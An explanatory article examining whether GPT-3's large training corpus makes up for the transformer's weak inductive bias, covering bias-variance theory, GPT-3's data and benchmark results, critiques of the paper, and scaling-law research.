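# Training data versus inductive bias in large transformer language models: the evidence from GPT-3 and since

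## Inductive bias, variance and the claim about data

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of existing writing. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, became the best-known early example and learned from far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime.

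A system that learns from examples must make assumptions to handle cases it has not seen. Researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias. The builders of older language software wrote in many assumptions about grammar and meaning by hand, while a transformer seems to contain few. A common explanation of why transformers still work so well is that the large amount of text they train on makes up for the missing assumptions.

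### Why examples never settle a rule

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle to show how learners with the same evidence can disagree. A teacher tells a pupil that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asks which other strings are valid. One pupil might answer "3,4 -> 5", reading the string as consecutive numbers. Another might answer "3,4 -> 3", thinking that valid strings share characters with the example. A third might see addition and answer "3,4 -> 7". The example fits all three rules. A further example, "2,3 -> 5", would rule out consecutive numbers but not addition, nor a rule that adds small numbers and does something else past a thousand. However many examples the teacher gives, some rules will fit all of them and still differ on the next case.

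Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, which Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. He defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Whether a given bias helps depends on the problem. For example, a preference for rules based on the number line helps if the teacher has such a rule in mind.

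The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s show that, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, no learner does better than any other. A learner can therefore outperform others only on problems that suit its inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, conclude that no completely general-purpose learning algorithm exists.

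### Hard limits and mere preferences

An inductive bias can forbid a rule outright or just rank it low, and more data can lead the learner to the rule only in the second case. Gordon and desJardins illustrate their account of bias with toy blocks. A learner sees a small blue cube that stays put on a table and a small red sphere that rolls off. If the learner can describe blocks only by size and colour, it will conclude that small blue blocks are stable, and no number of further blocks will bring it to the right answer, because it cannot express shape. A learner that can express shape but favours size and colour starts with the same wrong guess, but it can correct that guess after seeing a small blue sphere roll off the table.

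Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same point with polynomials. A statistician can keep a model from fitting noise with a hard limit, allowing only a straight line or a parabola. Alternatively, the statistician can allow every power of x up to the fifteenth and add a penalty that grows with the power, so that the model uses high powers only where low ones fail. If the points lie on a straight line, this flexible model still returns a straight line. Wilson tested both approaches and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial on three problems of varying complexity, and the penalised polynomial matched or beat the others at every data size. A model that can represent almost anything may therefore still have a strong inductive bias. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that soft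 preferences like this penalty shape what large neural networks learn more than hard limits do.

Inductive biases in neural networks come from three places:

- **The architecture**, meaning how the network's parts connect. A convolutional network, a design for images, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it sits.
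- **The training procedure.** This includes deliberate penalties like Wilson's, and also the choice of optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network. Goyal and Bengio point out that the resulting preferences are sometimes ones the designer never intended.
- **Earlier data.** A network that has already trained on one body of material brings preferences from it to the next. Griffiths and colleagues note that such a network can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from one that starts from scratch. A preference of this sort is a learned bias.

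### Statistical bias, variance and noise

Inductive bias is easily confused with statistical bias, which is the error a learner makes on average because its assumptions are wrong, however much data it gets. Variance is the error that comes from the learner's result changing with the particular sample it trained on. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) describes both kinds of error for neural networks.

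Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size from the same source, and training the learner afresh on each. At any given input x it will make a somewhat different prediction each time. Write f(x) for the prediction from one training set, m(x) for the average prediction over all the training sets, and g(x) for the true average outcome at x. The expected squared error on a new outcome is then

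(m(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − m(x))² + σ²

The first term is the squared statistical bias and the second is the variance. The last term, σ², is the noise, which is the scatter of real outcomes around g(x) that no predictor can remove. The sum has no other terms because f(x) − m(x) averages to zero over the training sets, and the noise in a new outcome also averages to zero.

Two extreme learners illustrate the trade-off between statistical bias and variance. One ignores its data and always returns the same curve, so it has zero variance but probably a large statistical bias. The other draws a curve through every training point. It is right on average at those points, but it fits all the noise, so its variance there is the full σ². An inductive bias reduces variance, and it adds statistical bias only if it doesn't suit the problem.

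Neural networks start training from random parameter values, so two runs on identical data can produce different networks. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) counts this as variance too, and cites earlier work in which the random start was the main source of variance for networks with more parameters than data points and fairly clean labels. Averaging the predictions of ten independently started networks cuts this part of the variance to about a tenth.

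### A worked example with lines and curves

Least-squares regression, which fits a formula to points by minimising the squared errors, is simple enough to give exact results. Bach (2020) proves in his lecture notes, *Learning theory from first principles*, that if the formula has the right form, fitting its p adjustable coefficients to n data points adds σ² × p/n to the error on top of the noise itself, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

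Each of the n outcomes contains independent noise of variance σ². Fitting p coefficients projects the outcomes onto a p-dimensional space, which keeps the noise in those p directions and discards the rest. The fit therefore absorbs p × σ² of noise in total, or σ² × p/n per point.

A straight line has two coefficients, and a ninth-degree polynomial has ten. The line needs 200 points to bring the variance down to one hundredth of σ². Fitting the polynomial relies on weaker assumptions and needs 1,000 points, five times as many, to reach the same variance.

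That is the case for assuming a line, provided the truth is a line. Suppose instead that the truth is the curve y = x², with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1. The best possible straight line is flat, at a height of one third, and its mean squared distance from the curve is 4/45, or about 0.089. More data will never reduce that figure. The polynomial has no such problem because x² is among the curves it can draw. Adding statistical bias and variance gives the error each model makes beyond the noise:

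| Data points | Straight line (2 coefficients) | Polynomial (10 coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 0.001 |

With fewer than 90 points, the wrong model does better. Geman and colleagues warn that on a small training set, a method with false assumptions may do better than a method with none. With more than 90 points, the flexible model does better, and its advantage keeps growing. The argument about language models and data is, in a sense, about which row of this table matches their situation.

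The formula is exact only for predictions at the same inputs the model trained on. For new inputs, Bach's simulations match it once n is large enough, and Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, cites a result with the same scaling, up to constants, when the inputs are random as well. The formula also requires at least as many points as coefficients. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of points, error on new inputs can climb steeply. In some models it falls again once the coefficients outnumber the points, a pattern called double descent.

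The example also shows how to detect variance. A fitted model usually has a lower error on its training points than on new data, because it has partly fitted the noise in the training points. In Bach's setting the expected error is σ² − σ² × p/n on the training points and σ² + σ² × p/n on fresh outcomes. He fitted six coefficients to noisy data from a parabola. With 10 points the training error was 0.02 and the test error 0.23. With 100 points they were 0.06 and 0.07, and with 1,000 both were 0.06. For language models the corresponding quantity is the train-validation gap, the difference between a model's score on its training text and its score on text held back from training. A wide gap is the usual sign of overfitting, or learning the noise.

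### How a transformer language model learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted links. Training adjusts these weights, which are called parameters, and the largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, in proportions the network computes from the text. This lets a pronoun pick up information from a noun fifty words back. At the end, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

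Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The optimiser then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and the process repeats on the next batch of text. Developers call this pretraining when the text is a large general collection and the training comes before any work on particular tasks. The loss is not a squared error, so the formula above does not apply to it as written, but a similar decomposition into bias and variance exists for losses of this kind.

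After pretraining, there are two main ways to get the model to do a specific task. The traditional one is fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. The other is in-context learning, which specifies the task in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, a user might type several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, which the model translates as it continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied in-context learning in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, usually giving the model 10 to 100 examples. They used the word "learning" but left open whether the model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw during pretraining.

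### The claim as five premises

In 1992, Geman and colleagues concluded from the bias-variance decomposition that a learner that assumes nothing would need prohibitively large training sets. They therefore judged complex tasks essentially impossible to learn unless someone first designed the right biases into the machine. The modern claim about data is that their analysis is right but the training sets needed are not prohibitively large. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise" and say that more data can compensate for weak assumptions, although they expected that scale would not be enough without further inductive biases.

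People still disagree about how strong the claim should be. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, discusses a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods relying on computation work best in the end. She distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft reading, that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation. Sutton said in September 2025 that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

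Applied to GPT-3, the claim breaks into five premises:

1. **Transformers build in little about language.** *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, describes the transformer as having removed most of the inductive bias that designers used to craft separately for each problem and type of data.
2. **A learner that builds in little has high variance.** This is the 1992 argument. With so many possible solutions open, the one that training lands on depends heavily on the particular sample.
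3. **Enough data brings the variance down.** In the least-squares case it falls in proportion to 1/n, and the flexible model ends up ahead because it has no false assumption holding it back.
4. **GPT-3's volume of data shows this happening.** A very large network with few built-in assumptions trained on a very large amount of text and came out performing well, which supporters of the claim put down to the text.
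5. **The recipe extends to new tasks.** GPT-3 could often do a job after a few examples in its prompt, so, the thought goes, what it gained from all that text was a general ability.

The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. Variance, as defined above, concerns new cases from the same source as the training data, but a new task may be out-of-distribution, meaning that its cases come from a different source or follow a different pattern. Goyal and Bengio stress that learning theory provides no guarantees for such cases without further assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related.

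## What was measured when GPT-3 was trained

The fourth premise of the claim is that GPT-3's training run shows a large volume of data making up for missing assumptions. Whether it does depends on what OpenAI varied and measured. Brown and colleagues trained eight transformers of the same design on the same mix and quantity of text, changing little besides the models' size. They tested all eight on more than forty tasks without further training.

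### The models and their text

The smallest of the eight has 125 million parameters in 12 layers. The largest, which is the one people usually mean by "GPT-3", has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, 1,400 times as many. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, which came from five sources:

| Source | Size in tokens | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
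| WebText2, web pages collected by scraping links | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1, books from the internet | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2, a second collection of such books | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

Training used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl but went through each Wikipedia article three or four times. The published figures don't fully agree. The sources' shares of the training mix add up to 101%, and WebText2's 22% share of the 300 billion training tokens would make about 3.5 complete passes through it, rather than the 2.9 reported.

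If Brown and colleagues had drawn text in proportion to the size of each source, Wikipedia would have made up 0.6% of the mix and WebText2 about 4%. They raised both shares at least fivefold because they had found that raw web text tends to be worse than curated text. As a result, the model saw some documents more than once. A model that sees the same article three times can start to learn its exact wording, which helps only on that article. The team accepted "a small amount of overfitting" on the better sources in exchange for better text, and limited the repetition by using every document in a source once before repeating any. By the figures in the table, about four fifths of the tokens were new to the model when it trained on them, so the run was close to single-pass training, in which nearly every step uses new data.

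The team also filtered its web pages, starting with 45 terabytes of compressed text that Common Crawl had gathered between 2016 and 2019. It trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as WebText, Wikipedia and books, from raw web pages. It always kept pages that scored 1. By the formula in the paper, a page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, and a page that scored 0 had a chance of about one in 500. This left 570 gigabytes. GPT-3's builders therefore wrote in few rules about language but were very selective about the text it learned from. They report that the filtering improved the model's loss on several kinds of text unlike its training data, but they give no figures.

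### The train-validation gap

A network with 175 billion parameters has a lot of room to memorise. The least-squares formula from the worked example doesn't apply to language models, but it shows why overfitting was a natural worry and why one might expect it to get much worse between the smallest model and the largest. With 175 billion coefficients and 300 billion data points, the formula gives an error on fresh data almost four times the error on the training data. For the smallest model, it gives practically equal errors.

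Brown and colleagues tracked each model's loss on its training text and on a validation set from the same mix of sources. All the models did somewhat worse on the validation set, but the gap grew only minimally with model size and training time, so the team concluded that most of it came from the validation text being harder. They reasoned that overfitting should widen the gap in larger models, which can memorise more, and later in training, when the model has seen more of the text before. Harder validation text would instead produce a similar gap in every model from early on. The team plotted these curves but did not report the size of the gap as a number.

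A validation set can't reliably measure overfitting if the training text contains copies of it, and text on the web is often copied. For example, a model could do well on a held-out news article from memory if the same article appeared on another site in the training data. The GPT-3 team therefore used fuzzy matching across all the documents to delete those that overlapped heavily with others, which shrank the data by 10% on average.

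The small gap between training and validation loss is still weaker evidence than it looks. Developers usually record the training loss on each batch before the model has adjusted to it. If Brown and colleagues did this too, then for any text that came up only once, the training loss was already a loss on unseen text. Overfitting could not have opened a gap there, however much the result depended on the particular sample. Only WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia, about a third of the mix, were repeated and could have produced one. The curves are good evidence that GPT-3 did not memorise those sources heavily, but much weaker evidence about variance, meaning how different the model would have been had it trained on a different 300 billion tokens.

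### Test questions in the training text

Many of the tests also come from the web, so a model may have trained on the questions. To prevent this, the team searched its training text for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and removed the match along with the characters around it. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the models would have cost too much. The largest had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, or ten years of continuous work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.

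The team instead estimated how much the leaked text had helped. For each test, it marked a question as "dirty" if it shared a string of words with the training text, usually between 8 and 13 words long, and as "clean" otherwise. It then compared the score on the clean questions with the score on all of them. In a quarter of the tests more than half of the questions were dirty, but most scores hardly changed. Some cases needed a closer look:

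- **Reading comprehension.** In three tests over 90% of the questions were dirty. In every overlap that the team inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions or answers about it.
- **LAMBADA**, which asks for the last word of a passage. A large part of the test really was in the training text. GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the clean questions and 86.4% overall.
- **Winograd schemas**, which ask what a pronoun refers to. The training text contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in a different format. The score fell from 88.6% to 86.2% on the clean ones.
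- **PIQA**, which asks about everyday physical situations. The score fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. A model 25 times smaller, with far less room to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the team suspected that the clean questions were simply harder. It could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

The team dropped five further tests, four based on Wikipedia plus the Children's Book Test, because GPT-3's training data contained nearly all of their content.

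For most tests, then, leaked questions probably don't explain the scores. But the contamination study looked only for word-for-word matches, so a reworded question would pass as clean, and the answer to a clean question may well be in the training text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 did equally well on the 83% of questions that were clean. It had to answer them without looking anything up, though, so it could hardly have known an answer that its training text never mentioned. The study therefore doesn't show that the model can go beyond its training data.

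### What the models could do from a prompt

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% of the questions right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, had scored 50.1% after fine-tuning on question answering. The score also rose with size at every step from the smallest model to the largest. Other tasks gave very different pictures, as these scores with many examples in the prompt show:

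| Task | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 57.5% | 71.2% | near 0 |
| Adding two numbers of up to three digits | 0.2% | 8.4% | 80.4% | near 0 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1% | 27.3% | 67.2% | near 0 |
| Winogrande (harder pronoun puzzles) | 51.3% | 70.0% | 77.7% | 50% |
| ANLI, third round | 35.0% | 34.5% | 40.2% | 33% |
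| WiC | 49.8% | 51.1% | 55.3% | 50% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | near 0 |

In ANLI, the model reads two pieces of text and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The seven smaller models all scored at about chance, and GPT-3 was clearly above chance only in the third round. In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 55.3% on the development set, the questions researchers use while setting up a test, but 49.4% on the official test questions, which is about chance. The team tried several phrasings of the question, and none worked well.

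Brown and colleagues observed that the benefit from examples often grows with model size, and they took this as a hint that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. The results on the symbol-removal task match this pattern. The smallest model got almost nothing right with or without examples, while GPT-3 scored 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. TriviaQA fits less well, since 64 examples added about 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model but only 7 for GPT-3, which already answered more questions correctly without examples.

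Brown and colleagues were also unsure whether examples in the prompt teach the model anything new, and thought the answer varied by task. Translation must be learned in pretraining, since nobody could learn French from a page of examples, while unscrambling words looked more like something the model learned from the prompt. They listed "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" among GPT-3's limitations, because it needs much more text than a person does. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. They thought that better algorithms or experience of the physical world might help. One would expect poor sample efficiency if GPT-3 had few built-in assumptions and had to learn from text instead, but also if its built-in assumptions were wrong.

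### What the run could and could not test

When GPT-3 was trained, larger transformers trained on the same text reached a lower loss on held-out text. Brown and colleagues plotted this loss against computing power and found that a trend from earlier, smaller experiments continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. They treated computing power as proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises both as a model works through its text and from a smaller model to a larger one. All eight finished models had trained on the same number of tokens, so they differed in computing power only because they had different numbers of parameters.

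Testing the claim about data requires at least two learners with different assumptions, each trained on several amounts of data. The worked example in the previous section compared a straight line and a ninth-degree polynomial at four data sizes. In that example's table, the GPT-3 run would fill one row, for a single data size, with increasingly flexible polynomials and no straight line.

GPT-3 trained on fewer tokens than some earlier models. RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, had 355 million parameters in its large version and trained on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3. T5 trained on 1 trillion. These totals count repeated text, so the comparison somewhat favors the older models. But Brown and colleagues describe their approach as training much larger models on many fewer tokens than usual. GPT-3's most distinctive feature was arguably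 its number of parameters.

The training curves can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more training. A model halfway through training has processed only 150 billion tokens, but it has also taken only half the steps. The team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, on a schedule that spanned most of the run, so a model stopped early differs from one whose whole training was fitted to a smaller dataset.

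The paper does not report variance either. Measuring it directly would mean training several models of the same size on different samples of text and comparing them, and the paper describes only one model at each size. This would have been very expensive at 175 billion parameters, though less so at 125 million.

GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so the numbers it computes for a word can't depend on later words. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might explain its poor results on WiC, ANLI and some of the reading tests, which involve comparing two passages or going back over a long one. They expected a fine-tuned bidirectional model, in which every word can draw on the words before and after it, to do better. If they are right, training on 300 billion tokens did not make up for an assumption built into the architecture. They did not test this, since all eight of their models run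 left to right.

So the run is equally consistent with the claim about data and with the rival explanation that the transformer's built-in assumptions happen to suit language well and that larger versions make better use of them.

### The argument over the paper

The public argument that followed was mostly about size and prompting. One of the earliest critics was nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* the week the GPT-3 paper came out. The blogger was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, and thought GPT-3 was just a bigger version of it. On this view, GPT-2 had already shown that scaling up a transformer works, and the new paper made the same point with larger numbers.

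The more substantial complaint was about learning from examples in the prompt. nostalgebraist argued that if GPT-3 really learned from them, its scores should keep climbing as more were added. The paper's plot for SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, showed a jump from no examples to one and then a fairly flat line. The average on the development questions was 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32, so the first example added more than twice as many points as the next 31 combined. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0 on the official test. The critique fits other tasks less well. In symbol removal, going from one example to 100 added 22 points. nostalgebraist admitted missing the paper's plot of this task on a first reading and called it the more impressive of the two plots.

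The arithmetic tests bothered nostalgebraist most. The team put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth that it couldn't from the first 49. Perhaps it rules out a strange system that is like addition except that "52" means 37. But as in the teacher's puzzle about "1,2 -> 3", inductive bias should be enough to rule that out, at least for a model that knows ordinary addition. Yet GPT-3 got 34% of its three-digit additions right with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with fifty. Either its bias toward ordinary addition was weaker than a schoolchild's, or the examples helped in some other way, for instance by making the format clear. The paper's results don't show which.

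The post also objected that the paper did not properly test GPT-3's use of new words. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 made-up words with definitions, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence using each, a test similar to ones psychologists use with children. The results looked good, but the team printed only five answers and calculated no score, while running full tests on dozens of tasks that nostalgebraist found far less interesting. The complaint seems fair, especially for readers who want to know how the model handles words that its training text can't have contained.

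In the comments on *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, one reader replied that the GPT-3 paper mattered for what it implied about learning from prompts as models grow. On several tasks, the reader argued, performance was flat across the smaller models and then jumped at the largest, so a poor score at one size was no reason to expect a poor score at the next. Nostalgebraist answered that the paper showed no clear trend of this kind, that performance on many tasks had levelled off well below that of fine-tuned systems, and that the supposed jumps were noise.

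Both were right about some of the tasks. On CB, one of the reader's examples, the score rose from 66% to 82% between the two largest models. But CB has only 56 questions, so the rise comes to nine more correct answers, and the scores of smaller models had varied by similar amounts. The jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, however, was measured on 2,000 questions and can't be noise. The third round of ANLI falls in between, with a rise of 5.7 points against a standard deviation that the team put at 1.2.

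A later comment defending the paper, in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* about forecasting AI progress, argued that GPT-3's impact came from establishing a trend and had nothing to do with its score on Penn Treebank, an old collection of text for testing language models. GPT-3 had set a record there, with a perplexity of 20.5 against 35.8 for the previous best. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and these figures correspond to losses of about 3.0 and 3.6.) That reading is reasonable, but the models that established the trend differed in size and were trained on the same amount of text.

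In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, particularly the view that describing prompting as a form of learning had caused a lot of confusion. The same author's follow-up, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), extended the complaint from the paper to the model. It argued that if scores from prompts are this hard to interpret, researchers don't know very well what GPT-3 can do and need more natural ways of finding out. The follow-up was published as an unfinished draft, and even then its author no longer endorsed all of it.

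Nostalgebraist also took some things back in the review. Nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI released GPT-3 as a product that worked this way. The review also acknowledged that the paper had covered a larger jump in scale than any before it, and that it is useful to know what happens over such a jump even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". Nostalgebraist still believed that large transformers are basically like small ones, but admitted that the original post had been too confident in presenting this as a consensus.

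## Whether more data helps by reducing variance

The claim's second premise is that a learner with few built-in assumptions has high variance, and its third is that enough data reduces that variance. GPT-3's developers measured neither, so the evidence has to come from theory and smaller experiments. Most of it suggests that more data reduces variance, but that this explains only a small part of why models like GPT-3 improve with more text.

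### Why counting parameters misleads

The least-squares formula from the worked example, σ² × p/n, gives the penalty for predictions at the training inputs. The penalty on new inputs is larger. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and n is greater than p + 1, it is σ² × p/(n − p − 1). With GPT-3's numbers, the total error would be 2.4 times that of a perfect predictor, so judging by its parameter count, we would expect GPT-3 to have failed badly.

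The same setting shows what happens when the coefficients outnumber the points. Suppose there are 100 points and the noise has a variance of 1. Once there are more than 100 coefficients, many different fits pass through every point. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind neural network training, picks the one with the smallest coefficients if it starts from zero. The variance is then n/(p − n − 1):

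| Coefficients | Variance on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 coefficients, only one fit passes through all the points, and it has to swing wildly to match the noise in each. With 1,000, there are many such fits, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise thinly over all of them. This is how double descent comes about.

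In the second descent, the preference for small coefficients shrinks the true pattern along with the noise. In this example, a fit with 1,000 coefficients misses nine tenths of the pattern on average. Such a model does well only if the true pattern lies mostly in directions where the inputs vary a lot, because the preference shrinks it less there. So even here, the result depends on whether the inductive bias suits the problem.

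Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, analysed a case closer to GPT-3, in which a linear model trains by gradient descent and uses each data point once. Its inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in most, with the variance in the i-th direction equal to 1/iᵃ for some a above 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that a model with M coefficients and N data points has a variance of about

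σ² × min(M, N^(1/a)) / N

Coefficients beyond N^(1/a) add almost no variance, because a single pass over the data hardly moves the model in the weakest directions and so barely fits the noise there. If a is 2 and N is 300 billion, N^(1/a) is about 550,000, so a linear model with 175 billion coefficients would have roughly the variance of one with 550,000. A transformer isn't a linear model, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to GPT-3, but it shows that variance can be several hundred thousand times smaller than a parameter count suggests.

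Large language models had kept improving with size, although textbook theory predicts that variance grows with model size and eventually makes larger models worse. To explain this, Lin and colleagues conjecture that variance is hard to see in language models because developers train them for only one or a few passes over the data, which leaves them underfitted. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* extended their analysis in 2025 and found that, under its assumptions, other errors still outweigh the variance when every training step uses the whole dataset.

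The second premise is therefore too simple. A transformer may have few built-in assumptions about language and still have low variance if its training procedure keeps it from learning most of the functions it could represent.

### What a small train-validation gap can show

Text that a model sees only once can't produce a gap between training and validation loss, however good or bad the model is. GPT-3's training and validation curves were therefore weak evidence about variance, and a small gap doesn't show that a model had enough data.

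For example, when the ninth-degree polynomial from the worked example is fitted to 20 points, variance adds 0.50 to its error. Its expected error on a twenty-first point, scored before refitting, includes this 0.50, and so does its expected error on any held-out point. The gap between the two expected errors is therefore zero, even though both include the full variance.

A language model can have a high loss even when the gap between its loss on seen and unseen text is small. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 59 million to 511 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, repeating the text the same number of times in different orders. Some models went through the whole text before starting again, while others repeated each chunk several times in a row before moving on to the next. Repeating chunks in a row raised the held-out loss by up to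 0.46 bits per byte. At roughly four bytes to a token, that is about 1.3 nats per token, a very large difference. Yet the same ordering nearly closed the gap between seen and unseen text, presumably because the models had forgotten most of what they saw early on.

A wide gap can also be misleading. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained two copies of the same image classifier, one on 50,000 images seen 100 times each and the other on 5 million images seen once. Both took the same number of steps with the same settings, so they differed only in whether the images repeated. No standard dataset was large enough, so they generated 6 million small synthetic images with one model and labelled them with another.

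The copy that reused its images learned to classify nearly all of them correctly, so it ended with a wide gap between training and test error. But its test error stayed close to that of the copy that had seen a hundred times as many different images. The team repeated the comparison with 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs of 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and the two copies' test errors were often within 3% of each other. In these experiments, the number of training steps affected test error far more than whether each step used new images.

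Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the convolutional one can. The convolutional network did much better when both trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, and it also learned much faster from a stream of fresh images. Its built-in assumptions about images helped even with unlimited data, because they let it learn more per step.

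It is uncertain how far this carries over to language. All the experiments used images, and they compared the copies only until the one with repeated images had nearly fitted its training set. They measured the probability that a network gave to wrong labels. Test loss, the measure reported for language models, diverged sharply between the two copies because the one that reused its images became extremely confident in its answers. The copies also differed more when there were few images or when the team left out the usual random cropping and flipping.

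### How fast the loss falls with more data

If data helped mainly by averaging away variance, the loss should fall at a recognisable rate. That rate can be estimated from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data or computing budget. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published a set of these in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a few months before the GPT-3 paper. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one transformer design on subsets of WebText2 ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. The loss was proportional to 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. At that rate, ten times as much data cuts the loss by about 20%, and halving the loss would take about 1,500 times as much data.

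Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out what exponent to expect from two ways in which data can help:

- **Averaging away variance.** The loss on D random examples scatters around its true value with a variance proportional to 1/D. This scatter shifts the trained network slightly, which leaves its test loss above the limit for unlimited data by an amount also proportional to 1/D. The exponent is 1, so ten times the data cuts the excess to a tenth. They measured this rate in networks with about a thousand parameters and far more examples than that.
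- **Learning finer structure.** Suppose a network handles a new case by interpolating between similar training examples. If the examples lie along a line, halving the distance between neighbours takes twice as many of them. On a surface it takes four times as many, and in d dimensions 2ᵈ times. The exponent is then proportional to 1/d, so it is small for complex data and differs from one kind of data to another.

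They call the first case variance-limited and the second resolution-limited. In experiments with artificial data, where they could set d, the exponents for learning finer structure were close to 4/d. The match was less clear on real images. They considered the resolution-limited case closer to how people train real networks.

The exponents of 0.095 and 1 aren't quite comparable. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, while Bahri and colleagues' exponent of 1 applies only to the part that more data can remove. Some loss will always remain because no model can predict text perfectly. Formulas that allow for this give exponents of about 0.28 to 0.37 for the removable part. At those rates, halving that part takes about 6 to 12 times as much data, compared with twice as much if the exponent were 1.

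The most natural inference is that language models improve with data mainly because they learn patterns they did not learn from less text. A model trained on too little text to learn a pattern makes much the same mistake whichever sample of that size it trains on. In the bias-variance decomposition, that error counts as bias, the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Unlike the bias of a straight line fitted to the curve y = x², it shrinks as the data grow.

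Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give an account of those patterns in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Words influence later words, and the influence fades with distance. A small text sample is enough to detect strong links between neighbouring words, but sampling noise hides the weak links between distant ones. The noise falls as 1/√D, where D is the amount of text. In TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they found that the strength of the links between tokens falls as 1/n^0.88 at a distance of n tokens. Setting the two equal gives a usable distance proportional to D^0.57, so with ten times the text a model can use context from about 3.7 times as far back.

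Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much easier the next token becomes to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text. Together, the two measurements predicted an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained on each collection matched these predictions well, with no constants adjusted to fit. The theory has passed its test only over distances of a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether it holds for the datasets and context lengths that companies use.

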